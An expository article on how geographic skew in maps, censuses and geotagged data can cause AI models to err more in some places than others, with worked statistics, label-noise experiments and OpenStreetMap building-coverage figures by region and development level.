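# Geographic skew in maps, censuses and geotagged data as a source of bias in AI models

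## The GEOINT principle and what it predicts about AI

Many AI models learn from georeferenced data, in which each record is tied to a place on Earth by coordinates, an address or a named area. Examples include street maps, censuses, satellite images and social media posts with a location tag. None of these covers the world evenly. Volunteer mappers have drawn some cities building by building and left other towns nearly blank, census-takers miss more people in some neighbourhoods than in others, and tagged posts come from places where people have phones and like to post. Coverage is the share of what exists in a place that appears in the data. Geographic skew is a patterned difference between places in coverage or data quality. A model has a geographic bias if it makes larger mistakes in some places than in others, beyond what chance would produce. The claim that skew in the data leads to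 bias in the model is empirical and could be false for a given model or task.

Geospatial intelligence, or GEOINT, is a profession that works with such data every day. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines it, roughly, as the analysis of imagery and location data to describe physical features and human activity on or near the Earth. *Geospatial Intelligence and National Security* (Baber, 2018) lists uses well beyond the military, including crop forecasts, disaster relief and the monitoring of arms treaties. It also notes that analysts now draw on social media and OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers edit, as well as on satellites and aircraft.

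AI already does part of this work. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) runs a programme called Maven, which detects and identifies objects in images and video. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, Maven has generated millions of data labels. In June 2025 the agency's director, Frank Whitworth, said that NGA now distributes some products marked "machine-generated GEOINT", as Breaking Defense reported in *'No human hands'*. A bias in the underlying data could therefore reach a reader before any analyst could notice it.

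### Bacastow's first principles

The principle comes from Todd Bacastow, who taught geospatial intelligence at Pennsylvania State University. In 2015 he ran a free online course on the subject, which enrolled more than 16,000 people by Penn State's count. For the final project, students used real data to choose a site for an Ebola treatment facility in Liberia. In the Earth Imaging Journal column *Defining 'First Principles' of Geospatial Intelligence* (2016), he recalls that colleagues told him to teach the principles when he was planning the course, but most had no answer when he asked what the principles were.

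He wanted a list partly for the profession's standing. Following the sociologist Andrew Abbott, he argued that professionals can defend their area of work by certifying techniques or by controlling the abstract knowledge behind them. He thought certification tends to fix people's roles, while principles let a field redefine its work as technology changes. He also wanted the list for teaching, because principles might save students from "buttonology", the habit of learning which button to press and little else.

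The column lists five principles of two types. Process principles describe a sequence of events that follows from human nature. Bacastow gave two of these. GEOINT seeks knowledge that gives a decision advantage, and analysis runs from a human to the technology and back to a human. Causal principles state a cause and its effect, such as water expanding when it freezes. He gave three of these. GEOINT reveals how the landscape and people's perceptions of the Earth constrain human intent; it seeks to anticipate patterns of life through time; and the data and technical systems that analysts use "are human creations". He drew a lesson for teachers from this last principle, that all data contain technical and human biases and that these influence the results of an analysis. He called the list a first cut and asked readers for comments.

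In the 2016 text, the word "biases" appears in the lesson, and the principle itself is only that people make data and systems. Handwerk's *Principles of Geospatial Intelligence*, a conference abstract with a nearly identical list, also calls data and systems "a human creation" and does not mention bias. The wording now in circulation, that data and technical systems "reflect human biases", is a later version that moves bias from the lesson into the principle and leaves out technical biases. This omission matters when someone tries to test the idea. When cloud hides a district from a satellite, the resulting gap fits easily among Bacastow's "technical" biases but is hard to call a human one.

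His principle about the human at both ends of an analysis is also somewhat relevant to AI, because a person at the final end may notice that a map looks suspiciously empty. Whitworth described products disseminated without human involvement, but added that targeting, warning and the safety of navigation may still need a human to double-check the model.

### Why the principle cannot fail a test

Bacastow's example of water and ice has a condition (freezing), a direction (expansion) and a measurable size, about nine per cent by volume. "All data contain biases" has none of these. It is consistent with a model doing worse in poor districts than in rich ones, and also with the reverse. If the model does equally well in both, a defender of the principle can answer that the biases cancelled out, or that they lie in some variable nobody has checked.

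This would probably not have troubled Bacastow much. He described first principles as self-evident truths from which people reason. Such a premise is useful in a classroom because it reminds students to ask who collected the data and why, but it doesn't contain enough to forecast where an AI model will fail.

The UK Statistics Authority's guidance for government statisticians, *Ethical considerations in the use of geospatial data for research and statistics* (2021), shows what the extra content might look like. It warns that people who collect more data where they expect an event will record more events there, whatever the true pattern. Analysts who look for knife crime in the inner city will find it, and may overlook trouble in the suburbs. Remote communities can lose out because little data about them exists. In the knife-crime example, the collector's expectations cause the bias, which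 makes the inner city look worse, relative to the suburbs, than it is. A study could check both the cause and the direction of this bias.

### Three meanings of bias

Some of the vagueness comes from the word "bias", which covers at least three different faults. For example, a model might estimate the population of small areas, half of them urban and half rural.

The developers might train the model on 90 urban records and 10 rural ones. This is an unrepresentative sample, a fault in the data that exists before the model is built. Or the finished model might put every figure 10 per cent too high. Statisticians call this bias, meaning that the estimates are off on average. Or the model might typically miss by 2 per cent in the towns and by 20 per cent in the countryside, with the high and low misses averaging out to zero in both. This is unequal error between places. It isn't bias by the statistician's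 definition, but it leaves a rural health planner with a much worse tool than an urban one.

Each fault can occur without the others. The model that overestimates by 10 per cent everywhere is wrong on average, but its percentage error is the same in town and country. The lopsided sample may do no harm if villages are so similar to small towns that ten examples are enough. A balanced sample can still leave unequal error, for instance if the model estimates population from visible roofs but trees hide the roofs in one region. Structural bias is unequal error that comes from the model's design or from the task and remains when the training data are balanced.

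McKenzie, Janowicz and Kessler (2025), in *Trust in foundation models and GenAI*, use "bias" for several of these faults. Most of their examples concern samples: air-quality measurements that are denser in affluent communities, wildlife records that cluster near transport routes, and gazetteers (directories of place names) that are more complete and accurate for Western countries. They also describe measurement bias, in which flawed instruments can make estimates too high or too low on average. They add that some geographic bias is useful, because a model ought to fit local norms and laws. This fourth usage is best kept separate, because a model that answers a privacy-law question differently in Germany and the United States has made no error if the correct answers differ.

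### Training data, labels, inputs and ground truth

A model that finds buildings in satellite images uses georeferenced data in both training and testing. The input is a small square of imagery, and the label is a set of building footprints, or outlines seen from above, that someone has attached to it. Many such pairs make up the training data. During training, an algorithm compares the model's output with the label and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the mismatch. The developers then test the model on pairs that they kept out of training. The labels used in training and testing are called ground truth.

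The name is too strong. In a later essay, *Partnering on AI Standards in GEOINT*, Bacastow writes that labelled data are only "assumed to reflect ground truth" and that what counts as expert truth is often provisional. He retells the story of an expert who had two minutes with an aerial image and predicted harmful bacteria from the vegetation, soil and bedrock. The expert could do this because of long familiarity with such terrain. If judgements like this become labels, the labels would probably be best for terrain that experts know well.

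Skew can harm a model through its training examples, labels or inputs. A region may supply few training pairs, which gives the model few examples of that region's buildings. Labels may be incomplete, and where the map lacks a building, training penalises the model for finding it. Inputs can also have hidden weaknesses. McKenzie and colleagues describe a team that interpolates scattered soil samples to a regular 5-metre grid. Accuracy drops with distance from the nearest sample, but a model that takes the grid as input receives no information about that uncertainty.

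Skew is most awkward when it affects the test data. If developers use the same incomplete map as ground truth, a model can score well while missing the unmapped buildings, and any it does find will count as false positives. The measured error is therefore least reliable where the map is least complete.

### Three predictions

If the principle is read as a claim about causes, it implies three predictions that evidence could contradict. Bacastow did not state these predictions. They rely on a stricter version of his principle, so they could be wrong even if the original is true.

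The first prediction is that coverage follows human factors, namely wealth, population, politics, language, internet access and the interests of whoever collects the data. Random gaps would count against this. So would gaps that cloud, terrain or sensor limits explain just as well, with human factors adding nothing among physically similar places. Because the list of human factors is long, some item on it will correlate with almost any pattern. A fair test therefore names the factor and the direction in advance, for example that poorer districts will have lower coverage than richer districts of similar size and terrain.

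The second prediction is that models err more where coverage is thin. McKenzie and colleagues argue that uneven data can produce a model that works well in data-rich areas and less reliably in data-poor ones, which is plausible, but they do not test it. Error that stayed level as coverage fell, or that was higher in well-covered places, would be evidence against the prediction, although level error may mean only that the ground truth was missing the same things as the training data. A correlation between thin coverage and higher error would not establish that thin coverage was the cause, because thinly covered places may also be harder to model for other reasons, such as small or irregular buildings.

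The third prediction, that adding data from thinly covered places reduces the error there, comes closest to a proper experiment. More data of any kind tends to help a model, so the comparison should be with a model given the same number of extra records from well-covered places. If the local data help no more than the other data, the prediction fails, probably because of structural bias or bad labels. This prediction matters most in practice because somebody deciding whether to pay for a new survey needs to know whether it would improve the model. It is quite possible that new data would make little difference even if coverage follows wealth and error follows coverage.

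### The Gini coefficient and Moran's I

Testing any of this requires a way to put a number on unevenness. Two measures are common, and they capture different things.

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally a quantity is shared among places, from 0, where all places have the same amount, towards 1, where one place has everything. For n places with values x₁ to xₙ and mean x̄, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

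In words: take the difference between every pair of places, ignore its sign, average over all pairs, and divide by twice the mean.

Moran's I measures whether neighbouring places have similar values. It needs a weight wᵢⱼ for each pair, usually 1 if the two places are neighbours and 0 if they are not. With W as the sum of all the weights,

I = (n / W) × [Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄)] / [Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²]

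The product in the numerator is positive when two neighbours are both above the mean or both below it, and negative when they are on opposite sides. A positive I therefore means clustering.

A hypothetical row of four map cells holds 9, 7, 3 and 1 mapped buildings, a mean of 5 per cell. The six pairs differ by 2, 6, 8, 4, 6 and 2, which add up to 28, or 56 counting each pair in both orders. So G = 56 / (2 × 16 × 5) = 0.35. For Moran's I, the deviations from the mean are 4, 2, −2 and −4, whose squares add up to 40. The three neighbouring pairs give products of 8, −4 and 8, which add up to 12, or 24 counting both orders. W is 6, so I = (4/6) × (24/40) = 0.4, which indicates clustering.

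Shuffling the same cells into the order 9, 1, 7, 3 leaves the Gini coefficient at 0.35, because it doesn't depend on position. Moran's I drops to about −0.93, since high and low cells now alternate. Random arrangements give an average I of −1/(n − 1), which is −0.33 for four cells and close to zero for thousands. With these four numbers, one random shuffle in twelve would produce a value as high as 0.4, so researchers in a real study need many more cells before they can call a cluster a pattern.

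Neither number identifies a cause. Wealth and cloud both cluster in space, so one would expect a high Moran's I from either. The Gini coefficient also depends on whether it is calculated from the number of mapped buildings or from coverage. If each of the four cells contains 10 buildings, the map covers 90, 70, 30 and 10 per cent of them, and the Gini coefficient of 0.35 describes real skew. If the cells contain 90, 70, 30 and 10 buildings, the map shows a tenth of the buildings in each, and the Gini coefficient of coverage is 0. Telling these cases apart requires an independent count of the buildings, which may not exist for thinly mapped places.

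## How uneven training data produces uneven error

Skewed data can raise a model's error in thinly covered places in at least five ways: too few examples, relationships that differ between places, missing labels, coordinates used as inputs, and maps made by earlier models. Even a complete count of the buildings missing from a map would therefore not show how a model trained on that map will err. The causes need separate treatment because extra local data, the remedy in the third prediction, should work well against some and poorly against others.

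### Too few examples

Training usually minimises the average error over all training examples. If 9,000 of 10,000 examples are urban, that average is 0.9 times the urban error plus 0.1 times the rural error. A change to the model that lowers urban error by one percentage point but raises rural error by eight lowers the average by 0.1 points, so the training algorithm will favour it.

A flexible model may never face this trade-off, because it can fit town and country at once. But it still has fewer rural examples to learn from, so what it learns about rural buildings depends more on which ones happened to be in the sample. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for the error of a group g, which could be a region:

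error ≈ σ² / n_g^p + τ² / n^q + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the number from all groups. The σ term is the error that only the group's own examples can reduce, and the τ term is the error that examples from any group can reduce. The exponents p and q set how fast these two terms shrink as data accumulate, and δ is the error that remains however much data there is. The values of σ, τ, p, q and δ can differ from group to group.

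Two extreme cases show how the formula works. If developers train a separate model for each region, data from other regions don't improve that region's model, and τ is zero. If location makes no difference to the task and the model reflects this, σ is zero and only the total amount of data matters. Most cases are probably in between. For example, house prices might rise with floor area at the same rate everywhere but start from a different level in each region. Sales from every region then help to estimate the rate, but only local sales help to estimate a region's starting level.

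In this example, the shared term is negligible and a group's error is a floor plus 3/√n, where n is the number of examples from that group. An error of 0.082 means 8.2 per cent of answers are wrong.

| Urban / rural examples | Urban floor | Rural floor | Urban error | Rural error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 / 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.082 | 0.145 |
| 5,000 / 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
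| 9,000 / 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.082 | 0.215 |
| 5,000 / 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.092 | 0.162 |

If the minimum achievable error is the same in towns and the countryside, balancing the data removes the whole gap and raises error in towns by one percentage point. If the minimum is higher in the countryside, perhaps because trees hide the roofs, balancing lowers rural error by about five points and leaves a gap of seven. This remaining gap is structural bias, and adding more rural examples would not bring rural error below 0.12.

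The curve 3/√n is realistic for at least one task. Rolf and colleagues trained a network to sort photographs of two groups, animals (birds and horses) and vehicles (planes and cars), by whether the subject moves by air or by land. Their fitted curves were about 3.6/n^0.47 for animals and 2.6/n^0.54 for vehicles, and the other group's data contributed almost nothing to either. The floors in the table, however, are invented.

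Rolf and colleagues showed that, under their formula, if groups differ only in size, a developer minimises average error by giving small groups a larger share of the training data than their share of the population. The best share for each group is proportional to its population share raised to the power 1/(p + 1). With p at one half and a population that is 10 per cent rural, the best training set is about 19 per cent rural. Compared with proportional sampling, this barely changes average error, from 0.088 to 0.087, but reduces rural error from 0.145 to 0.119, so the average is a poor guide to rural error. In their experiments, average error also stayed fairly flat over a wide range of training mixtures while the error of individual groups varied considerably.

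The formula is more useful for understanding the problem than for planning a survey. On images of skin lesions, the fitted exponents for the group's own data were 0.20 and 0.13, much lower than in the photograph task. Doubling a group's data cuts that group's term in the formula by 29 per cent when the exponent is 0.5, but by only 13 per cent when it is 0.2. The fits are also unstable. When Rolf and colleagues used each of ten pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews to choose the mix of two genres for a new set of 40,000, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82 per cent.

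The formula also assumes that more data never hurts, which proved false in one of the tests. The skin images came from several studies. One study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all of its images showed benign lesions. Without that study, the model ranked lesions from the other studies more accurately, scoring 0.905 instead of 0.890 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A large batch of records from one well-covered city could conceivably do similar harm to a model meant for the whole country.

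### Different relationships in different places

The scaling formula accounts for the number of examples but not for whether they agree. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, distinguishes feature shift, in which the inputs change, from label shift, in which the inputs stay the same but the right answers change. Its example of label shift is a mosquito bite, which is little cause for worry on a summer holiday in Europe but can mean malaria in parts of Africa.

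Houses are an example of feature shift. *OT on the Map* (2026) points out that houses in the United States and Egypt look different from above because architecture, town planning and the environment differ. It adds that developers commonly train models on data-rich regions and use them in under-sampled ones. A model trained mostly on American roofs may fail to recognise Egyptian ones, even though what it has learned about American roofs still holds in Egypt. As in the previous route, adding Egyptian examples should fix the problem.

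When the same input has different right answers in different places, the training examples contradict each other. Suppose 20 per cent of metal-roofed households are poor in region A and 80 per cent are poor in region B, and the model cannot tell the regions apart. If nine-tenths of the metal roofs in the training data are in A, the model's best single estimate of the probability that a metal-roofed household is poor is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. That is off by 0.06 in A and by 0.54 in B. Ten times more data in the same proportions would leave the estimate at 0.26. Balancing the data would move it to 0.50, which is off by 0.30 in both regions, making the model much less accurate in A and still inaccurate in B.

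What the model lacks is information about which region it is looking at. Statisticians write the general case as a regression whose coefficients depend on location, and *Do Location Encoders Capture Spatial Effects?* (2026) tests models on data of this form:

y = β₀(place) + β₁(place) · x₁ + β₂(place) · x₂

In the roof example, x₁ is the metal roof and its coefficient differs between A and B. A model that receives the region as an extra input can learn both values. With ten metal roofs from B, its estimate for B would typically be within about 0.13 of the truth, while the pooled estimate, made without them, is off by 0.54. Real models estimate many more quantities, so they would need many more local examples.

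### Missing labels

So far the labels have been correct. Labels from an incomplete map teach the model that unmapped buildings are empty ground.

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, worked out what this does to a model in the simplest case. Their subject was a database of proteins, but the algebra is the same for buildings. Let x be a small patch of image, let y = 1 if it contains a building, and let s = 1 if the map shows one. Only real buildings get labels, so the probability of a label is the probability of a building times the probability that the map includes it:

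P(s = 1 | x) = P(y = 1 | x) × P(s = 1 | y = 1, x)

If mappers left buildings out completely at random, the last factor is a constant, c, the share of buildings that have labels. The model trains on s because y is unavailable. If it is well calibrated, meaning that it accurately predicts the probability of a label, its output is c times the true probability of a building.

With c = 0.3, a patch that certainly contains a building gets an output of 0.3. Developers commonly count an output above 0.5 as a detection, so the model detects no buildings at this or any other value of c up to 0.5. At c = 0.6, it detects buildings only in patches whose true probability of containing one is above 0.83.

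The error is easy to correct in this case. All the outputs have shrunk by the same factor, so their order is unchanged, and lowering the threshold to 0.5c (here 0.15) restores the correct decisions. Elkan and Noto estimated c from the model's average output on labelled examples held out of training. In a simulation where the true value was 0.2, twenty such examples gave an estimate of 0.193.

Experiments with neural networks confirm that the effect runs in the same direction, although the decline is more gradual. Liu, Albrecht and colleagues (2024), in *AIO2*, randomly removed buildings from complete labels for aerial images of the Boston area and satellite images of ten German cities. They trained networks on the incomplete labels and tested them on complete ones. Recall is the share of real building area that the network finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real.

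| Labels removed | Boston recall | Boston precision | Germany recall | Germany precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 85% | 61% | 69% |
| 30% | 64% | 87% | 46% | 72% |
| 50% | 44% | 87% | 31% | 77% |
| 70% | 24% | 87% | 17% | 78% |

Recall falls roughly in proportion to the share of labels that remain. Multiplying the Boston figure of 83 per cent by 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 gives 58, 42 and 25 per cent, close to the observed values. The theory predicts zero recall in the last two rows. Observed recall was probably higher because the networks weren't calibrated. Their training objective also rewarded overlap with the labels, and by the end of training they had partly memorised individual labels.

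Networks learn to omit unlabelled buildings quite late in training. Early on, the Boston network detected many of the buildings whose labels Liu and colleagues had deleted, because those buildings looked like the labelled ones. Its performance then levelled off for a while before it began to fit the gaps in the labels. Intersection over union (IoU), a common score for such work, is the area that prediction and truth share divided by the total area they cover. With 70 per cent of labels removed, the Boston network reached an IoU of 54 per cent during training but finished at 23 per cent, compared with 72 per cent when trained on complete labels.

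Neither precision nor overall accuracy reveals any of this. *Impact of Training Set Size on the Ability of Deep Neural Networks* describes a similar experiment on images of Rotterdam's port, where buildings covered so little of the area that a network that labelled every pixel as background would have been 92.8 per cent accurate. Relative to their own best performance, networks with the largest training set lost the least from missing labels, and those with the smallest lost the most. An incomplete map would therefore reduce performance more in a region with few training images.

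Leaving objects out of labels also looks serious compared with other labeling errors. In *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors*, Saif, Rahman and colleagues (2026) compared missing objects with shifted labels, loosely drawn outlines and low-resolution labels, adjusting each error's severity so that all left the labels equally far from the truth. Missing objects did the most damage on their building-footprint dataset, and random shifts did the least on all nine datasets that had the full comparison. They also tested geospatial foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on Earth observation data, and found that no choice of pretraining data made a model consistently more robust to bad labels.

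### When the gaps follow a pattern

Elkan and Noto's correction assumes that labels are missing at random, but in real maps they are not. According to *Using Social Media Images for Building Function Classification* (2022), volunteers often add houses to OpenStreetMap in bulk, so some neighbourhoods are nearly complete while others have no footprints at all. Paid labelling can have a similar problem. *Mapping the world population one building at a time* (2017) reports that labellers made many mistakes on rural images, which were often of poor quality and contained few buildings, and that they tended to answer "no building".

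Suppose the map includes 90 per cent of urban buildings and 30 per cent of rural ones, and the model can tell urban images from rural ones. Its outputs are then 0.9 times the true probability in towns and 0.3 times in the countryside. An urban shed with a true probability of 0.4 gets 0.36, while a rural house that is certainly there gets 0.30. The shed now ranks above the house, so no single threshold will separate buildings from empty ground. A correction needs a separate c for each kind of place, or even for each building. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* notes that existing methods either estimate these individual probabilities or make very restrictive assumptions about how labels come to be missing, and proposes a more general assumption.

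In this example, the model does worse in the countryside because it can recognise rural areas and learns that buildings there seldom have labels. If it could not tell town from country, it would apply one blended c to both, and urban labels would partly make up for the rural gaps.

More data does little to fix this sort of gap. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) found that larger training sets raised accuracy under every kind of label error it tested except errors that depend on the features of the image. When errors are unrelated to the image, the clean examples eventually outweigh them. But when a map leaves thatched roofs unlabeled, each new batch from that map repeats the omission. The third prediction therefore depends heavily on whether "adding data" means more images with the existing labels or new labels that are complete.

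Flawed map labels can still be useful. *Learning Aerial Image Segmentation from Online Maps* (2017) found that OpenStreetMap labels worked well with a much larger training set, and that they improved results even when good hand-drawn labels were available. They did worse than hand-drawn labels when the training data covered only about two square kilometres. *Map Generation from Large Scale Incomplete and Inaccurate Data Labels* (2020) also reports good results with OpenStreetMap labels, but predicts that models trained on incomplete labels will detect too few buildings.

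### Coordinates as inputs

Giving the model a location is the obvious answer to relationships that vary between places, but it also gives the model something to memorise.

Developers usually feed coordinates to a model through a location encoder, which turns a latitude and longitude into a long list of numbers. *Tissot indicatrix for location encoders* (2026) divides the encoder into a fixed formula, such as sines and cosines of the coordinates, which produces the initial numbers, and a neural network that transforms them. What the network learns depends on its training data. One encoder learned by predicting which species occur at a location, and another by learning about climate. An encoder that learns from wildlife records could therefore pick up their geographic skew and pass it on to any model that uses the encoder.

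Coordinates do the most harm when the other inputs are uninformative. *Performance and Generalizability Impacts of Incorporating Location Encoders into Deep Learning* (2025), which deals with fine-particle air pollution in the United States, explains why. If inputs such as weather and land use predict pollution poorly, the model can reduce its training error most easily by using coordinates to tell records apart. It then learns the typical pollution level around each monitor and little about what causes pollution. This works well near monitors, which McKenzie and colleagues described as denser in affluent communities. Far from any monitor, the model has learned no local level, and its estimate may be little better than a guess based on the nearest region in its training data.

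According to the same study, including coordinates can still help because location can stand in for unmeasured predictors, such as a regional industry or a local way of heating houses. Whether thinly covered places benefit depends on how many examples they have. Similarly, Rolf and colleagues found that when they added group membership to a model's inputs, error could rise more steeply for groups of people with very little training data, probably because the model had too few examples to learn the parts specific to each group.

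In *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts*, Crasto and Rolf (2025) wrote that coordinates were known to improve overall performance but that nobody had studied their effect on generalisation between regions. As a compromise, they proposed a model that uses coordinates to infer a blend of broad region types, then takes that blend into account when making its prediction. This gave the best results so far on two datasets from WILDS, a benchmark for testing models on data that differs from their training data. The results suggest that coordinates can help a model transfer between regions, provided that its design discourages it from treating each location as unique.

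### Maps made by earlier models

Models now produce many maps, which developers use as labels to train other models. Any geographic bias in the first model then carries over into the second model's training data.

A simple calculation shows how this could compound. Suppose that a detector finds 90 per cent of urban buildings and 60 per cent of rural ones, and that a second detector trains only on the resulting map. Suppose also that the second detector's recall in each kind of place equals the first's multiplied by the share of buildings labelled on the map, which is roughly in line with the proportional decline in recall that Liu and colleagues observed. The second detector then finds 81 per cent of urban buildings and 36 per cent of rural ones, and a third, trained on the second's map, finds 73 and 22 per cent. The urban rate rises from one and a half times the rural rate to more than three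 times, even though nobody has collected new skewed data.

This is close to a worst case. In practice, developers add human labels, check the results and adjust thresholds. A model may also find buildings that its training map lacked. Many developers deliberately train models on the predictions of other models, a technique called self-training. *Continental-Scale Building Detection from High Resolution Satellite Imagery* (2021) used it for a detector covering Africa, alongside hand-labelled images that were most concentrated in East and West Africa. Self-training lets a detector learn from places without human labels, but the predicted labels for those places depend on what a model learned elsewhere.

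When Liu and colleagues used a network's current predictions to fill gaps in its labels, training partly collapsed. The corrections worked when they instead used predictions from a running average of the network's past versions, which is more stable.

Saif and colleagues tested one round of training on older or automatic labels, which came from existing map products, emergency flood maps or an algorithm's output. They compared the resulting models with models trained on better labels of the same images. They scored the models by intersection over union (IoU), averaged over classes, and used the same measure for agreement between the two sets of labels.

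| Substitute labels | Agreement with better labels | Loss in model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic cloud mask | 0.33 | 32.4 points |
| 30-metre US land-cover map (EnviroAtlas images) | 0.48 | 24.6 points |
| 30-metre US land-cover map (Chesapeake images) | 0.57 | 21.4 points |
| 500-metre satellite land-cover product | 0.68 | 4.8 points |
| Emergency flood maps | 0.89 | 0.8 points |

The loss grows steadily as agreement falls. The quality of the labels may matter more than their source. On the Chesapeake images, artificially coarsened labels did almost exactly as much damage as the real land-cover map of the same quality. A model-made map should therefore be safe to train on if it is accurate everywhere, but the errors in model-made maps can follow patterns. *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps* (2024) cites a comparison of two widely used forest maps of Mexico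 that differ significantly, so at least one of them misclassifies land. Saif and colleagues did not break their losses down by region or run a second round, so the compounding in the calculation above remains a theoretical possibility.

A model's output can also feed back into the data used to test it. *Map Generation from Large Scale Incomplete and Inaccurate Data Labels* took houses that its model had found and OpenStreetMap lacked, added them to the reference labels for a subset of images, and scored the model again. The score rose, but it would have risen even if the added houses did not exist, so such additions need a separate check. The paper shows imagery to support them.

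### When skew does little harm

Skew alone doesn't cause uneven error by any of these routes, so a lopsided training set can be harmless. If the labels are sound, it should be harmless when the relationship between input and answer is the same everywhere, the model is flexible enough to represent that relationship, and even the least-represented places have enough data.

The last condition concerns the absolute number of examples. If the earlier example, with equal floors of 0.05, had a hundred times as much data, it would have 900,000 urban and 100,000 rural examples. The ratio would still be nine to one, and the Gini coefficient would be unchanged. But the errors would be 0.053 and 0.059, and the gap would shrink from 6.3 percentage points to 0.6. A measure of unevenness alone therefore cannot predict the size of a model's geographic bias.

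Flexibility matters because a single relationship can have different slopes over different ranges. Suppose population rises with roof area along a single curve, with towns on one stretch and villages on another. A model that can only fit a straight line will fit the towns, which supply most of the data, and mispredict the villages. A more flexible model that can fit the curve may do well in both.

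It is harder to judge from outside whether the relationship is effectively the same in two groups, but retraining a model with different shares of each group offers a way to check. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) kept the dataset size fixed and varied one group's share from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. Leaving older patients out of a chest X-ray dataset made no difference to accuracy on older patients, but leaving one source of pictures out of a skin image dataset reduced accuracy on that source by almost 10 per cent. Neither a group's scarcity in the original training data nor the model's initial performance on the group reliably predicted whether a larger share would help it.

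A better predictor was the distance between the groups in the model's internal representation, the list of numbers a network computes from an input before making its final decision. Alloula and colleagues proved a version of this. For examples from two groups with the same correct answer, let ε be the largest difference between the groups in the probability that an example's representation falls in any given set. If the representation stays fixed, changing the mix of groups in the training data can change one group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. When ε is near zero, the model represents the two groups in nearly the same way, so what it learns from one group's examples also applies to the other.

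In one experiment, a network sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. Half the digits were red and half green. The mix of digits above and below five in the training data mattered a lot, but the colour mix hardly mattered, because colour has nothing to do with whether a number is odd. In larger models for medical images, the groups that were furthest apart differed in how the picture was taken, and balancing these groups helped more than balancing by gender or ethnicity.

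None of these groups was geographic, and the tests covered only two-way classification, so applying the result to places is a guess. Regions that differ in building materials, vegetation and sun angle may resemble the imaging groups more than the demographic ones, in which case coverage would matter. A developer could measure the separation between regions before paying for a survey, but this requires some labelled examples from the thinly covered region, and small samples tend to exaggerate the separation.

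## Gaps in maps, and building detectors that might repeat them

OpenStreetMap supplies labels for many building detectors, so its gaps can pass into their training data. It is also a good place to test the first prediction, that coverage follows human factors, because the project records every edit. Researchers can see both where the gaps are and who mapped the rest.

### Who draws OpenStreetMap

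Most buildings enter OpenStreetMap when a contributor traces the outline of a roof from a satellite image. The project began in Western European cities in the early 2000s and still relies mainly on volunteers, who choose what they map.

Humanitarian campaigns direct some of that effort. The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team recruits volunteers online to trace buildings and roads where a disaster has struck or where aid workers need a map. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak in Guinea, Médecins Sans Frontières used the resulting maps to find affected communities. Employees of Apple, Meta, Microsoft and other companies also edit the map, mostly its roads. They have edited nearly a fifth of the world's road network but account for only about 0.1 per cent of the building data in cities.

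In *A spatio-temporal analysis investigating completeness and inequalities of global urban building data*, Herfort, Lautenbach and colleagues (2023) calculated these shares for buildings and estimated how much is missing from each city's map.

### Coverage of 13,189 cities

There is no full record of the world's buildings to compare OpenStreetMap with, so Herfort and colleagues predicted how much building area each city ought to have. They divided 13,189 urban centres, each with at least 50,000 people, into one-kilometre squares. For about half of the centres, they had building data from governments or from Microsoft's detector. They used these data to train a random forest, a model that averages the answers of many decision trees. It predicts the building area in a square from land cover, population, night-time lights, the length of the main roads and a regional index of human development.

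Coverage is then the building area on the map divided by the predicted area. A city with 6 square kilometres of mapped buildings and a prediction of 20 has a coverage of 30 per cent. To test the model, the team held back whole blocks of neighbouring squares, because adjacent squares are so alike that a random split would make the model look more accurate than it was. The estimates for cities were off by about 6 percentage points on average, and by about 9 in Sub-Saharan Africa.

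In January 2023, coverage was above 80 per cent in 1,848 centres and below 20 per cent in 9,163, which held almost half of the urban population. The average was 24 per cent. Coverage was 41 per cent in cities of more than 1.5 million people and 23 per cent in those of fewer than 200,000.

| Region | Average coverage | Humanitarian share of mapped buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Europe and Central Asia | 71% | 1% |
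| North America | 64% | under 1% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 30% | 51% |
| East Asia and Pacific | 20% | 13% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 20% | 15% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 12% | 17% |
| South Asia | 9% | 18% |

Some of the model's weaknesses make low coverage look higher than it is. If Microsoft's detector overlooked buildings in the training cities, the predicted area is too low and the coverage estimate is too high. The same happens where OpenStreetMap lacks roads as well as buildings, because road length is one of the inputs. Road mapping had barely started in about a tenth of the centres in South Asia and in the Middle East and North Africa. In the held-out tests, however, the model tended to underestimate coverage slightly in Sub-Saharan Africa and North America.

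### Development, campaigns and Chinese law

Herfort and colleagues grouped the centres by their region's human development, an index that combines education, health and standard of living. They found a stranger pattern than the rise in coverage with wealth that a simple version of the first prediction implies. The last column below is a rough calculation of each group's coverage without the humanitarian share.

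| Human development | Coverage | Humanitarian share | Coverage without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 59% | 2% | 58% |
| High | 17% | 16% | 14% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 10% |
| Low | 28% | 52% | 13% |

The least developed places have better maps than those in the two middle groups, apparently because of the humanitarian mapping campaigns. Without the campaigns, coverage would be between 10 and 14 per cent in all three lower groups. This estimate is rough, because the humanitarian share is of all the mapped buildings in a group while coverage is an average over cities, and because other volunteers might have mapped some of these places if the campaigns had not. But it suggests that coverage differs with development mainly between the most developed group and the rest.

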